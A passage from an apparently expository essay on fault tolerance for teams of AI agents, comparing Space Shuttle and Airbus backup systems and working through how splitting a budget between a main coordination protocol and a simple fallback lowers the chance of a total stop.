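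The Shuttle's developers spent much of their time on such decisions. Chevers describes as many as five or six versions of the same starting values at different sites. Engineers comparing results wasted considerable time explaining differences that could turn out to be trivial. In the early months, they sometimes couldn't tell whether two sets of results came from the same program.

Combining protocols can also create new failures. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the rate of coordination failures in hybrid teams was more than twice the sum of the rates for orchestrated and debating teams.

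Maintaining a second protocol takes effort every week, while a failure that stops all workers may never happen, so an operator will always be tempted to drop it. Dropping it is reasonable if the work is easy to repeat, but harder to justify if a total stop would do lasting damage.

### A full protocol with a simple spare

Airbus and NASA each put most of their effort into one capable system and added a simpler one, rather than building two equal systems. The Airbus computers also have a simpler mode. If the aircraft loses all three units that supply air and motion data, the computers stop protecting the pilot from dangerous manoeuvres, and the aircraft handles much like a conventional one.

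The same idea looks better than an even split in the earlier example. If the operator spends 90 percent of the budget on the main protocol and 10 percent on a fallback, and a protocol's chance of failure is still inversely proportional to its budget, the main protocol fails 1.11 percent of the time. If the fallback works in four out of five of those failures, the chance of a total stop is 0.22 percent. For two equal protocols to do as well, the correlation between their failures would have to be below about 0.09. Even if the fallback works in only one failure out of ten, the operator is no worse off than with the whole budget spent on one protocol. The four-out-of-five figure is an assumption, since nobody has published one for teams of agents.

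In a simple fallback for coding agents, a person could assign the tasks, workers would send no messages, and a program would merge one change at a time after running the tests. This would be slow, but it would avoid most of the components that might have failed. The fallback must not share the main protocol's project file or message router, or it could fail for the same reason. The operator should also practise switching to it while the main protocol still works, because the Shuttle's engineers discovered only on launch day that their two systems could fail to connect.
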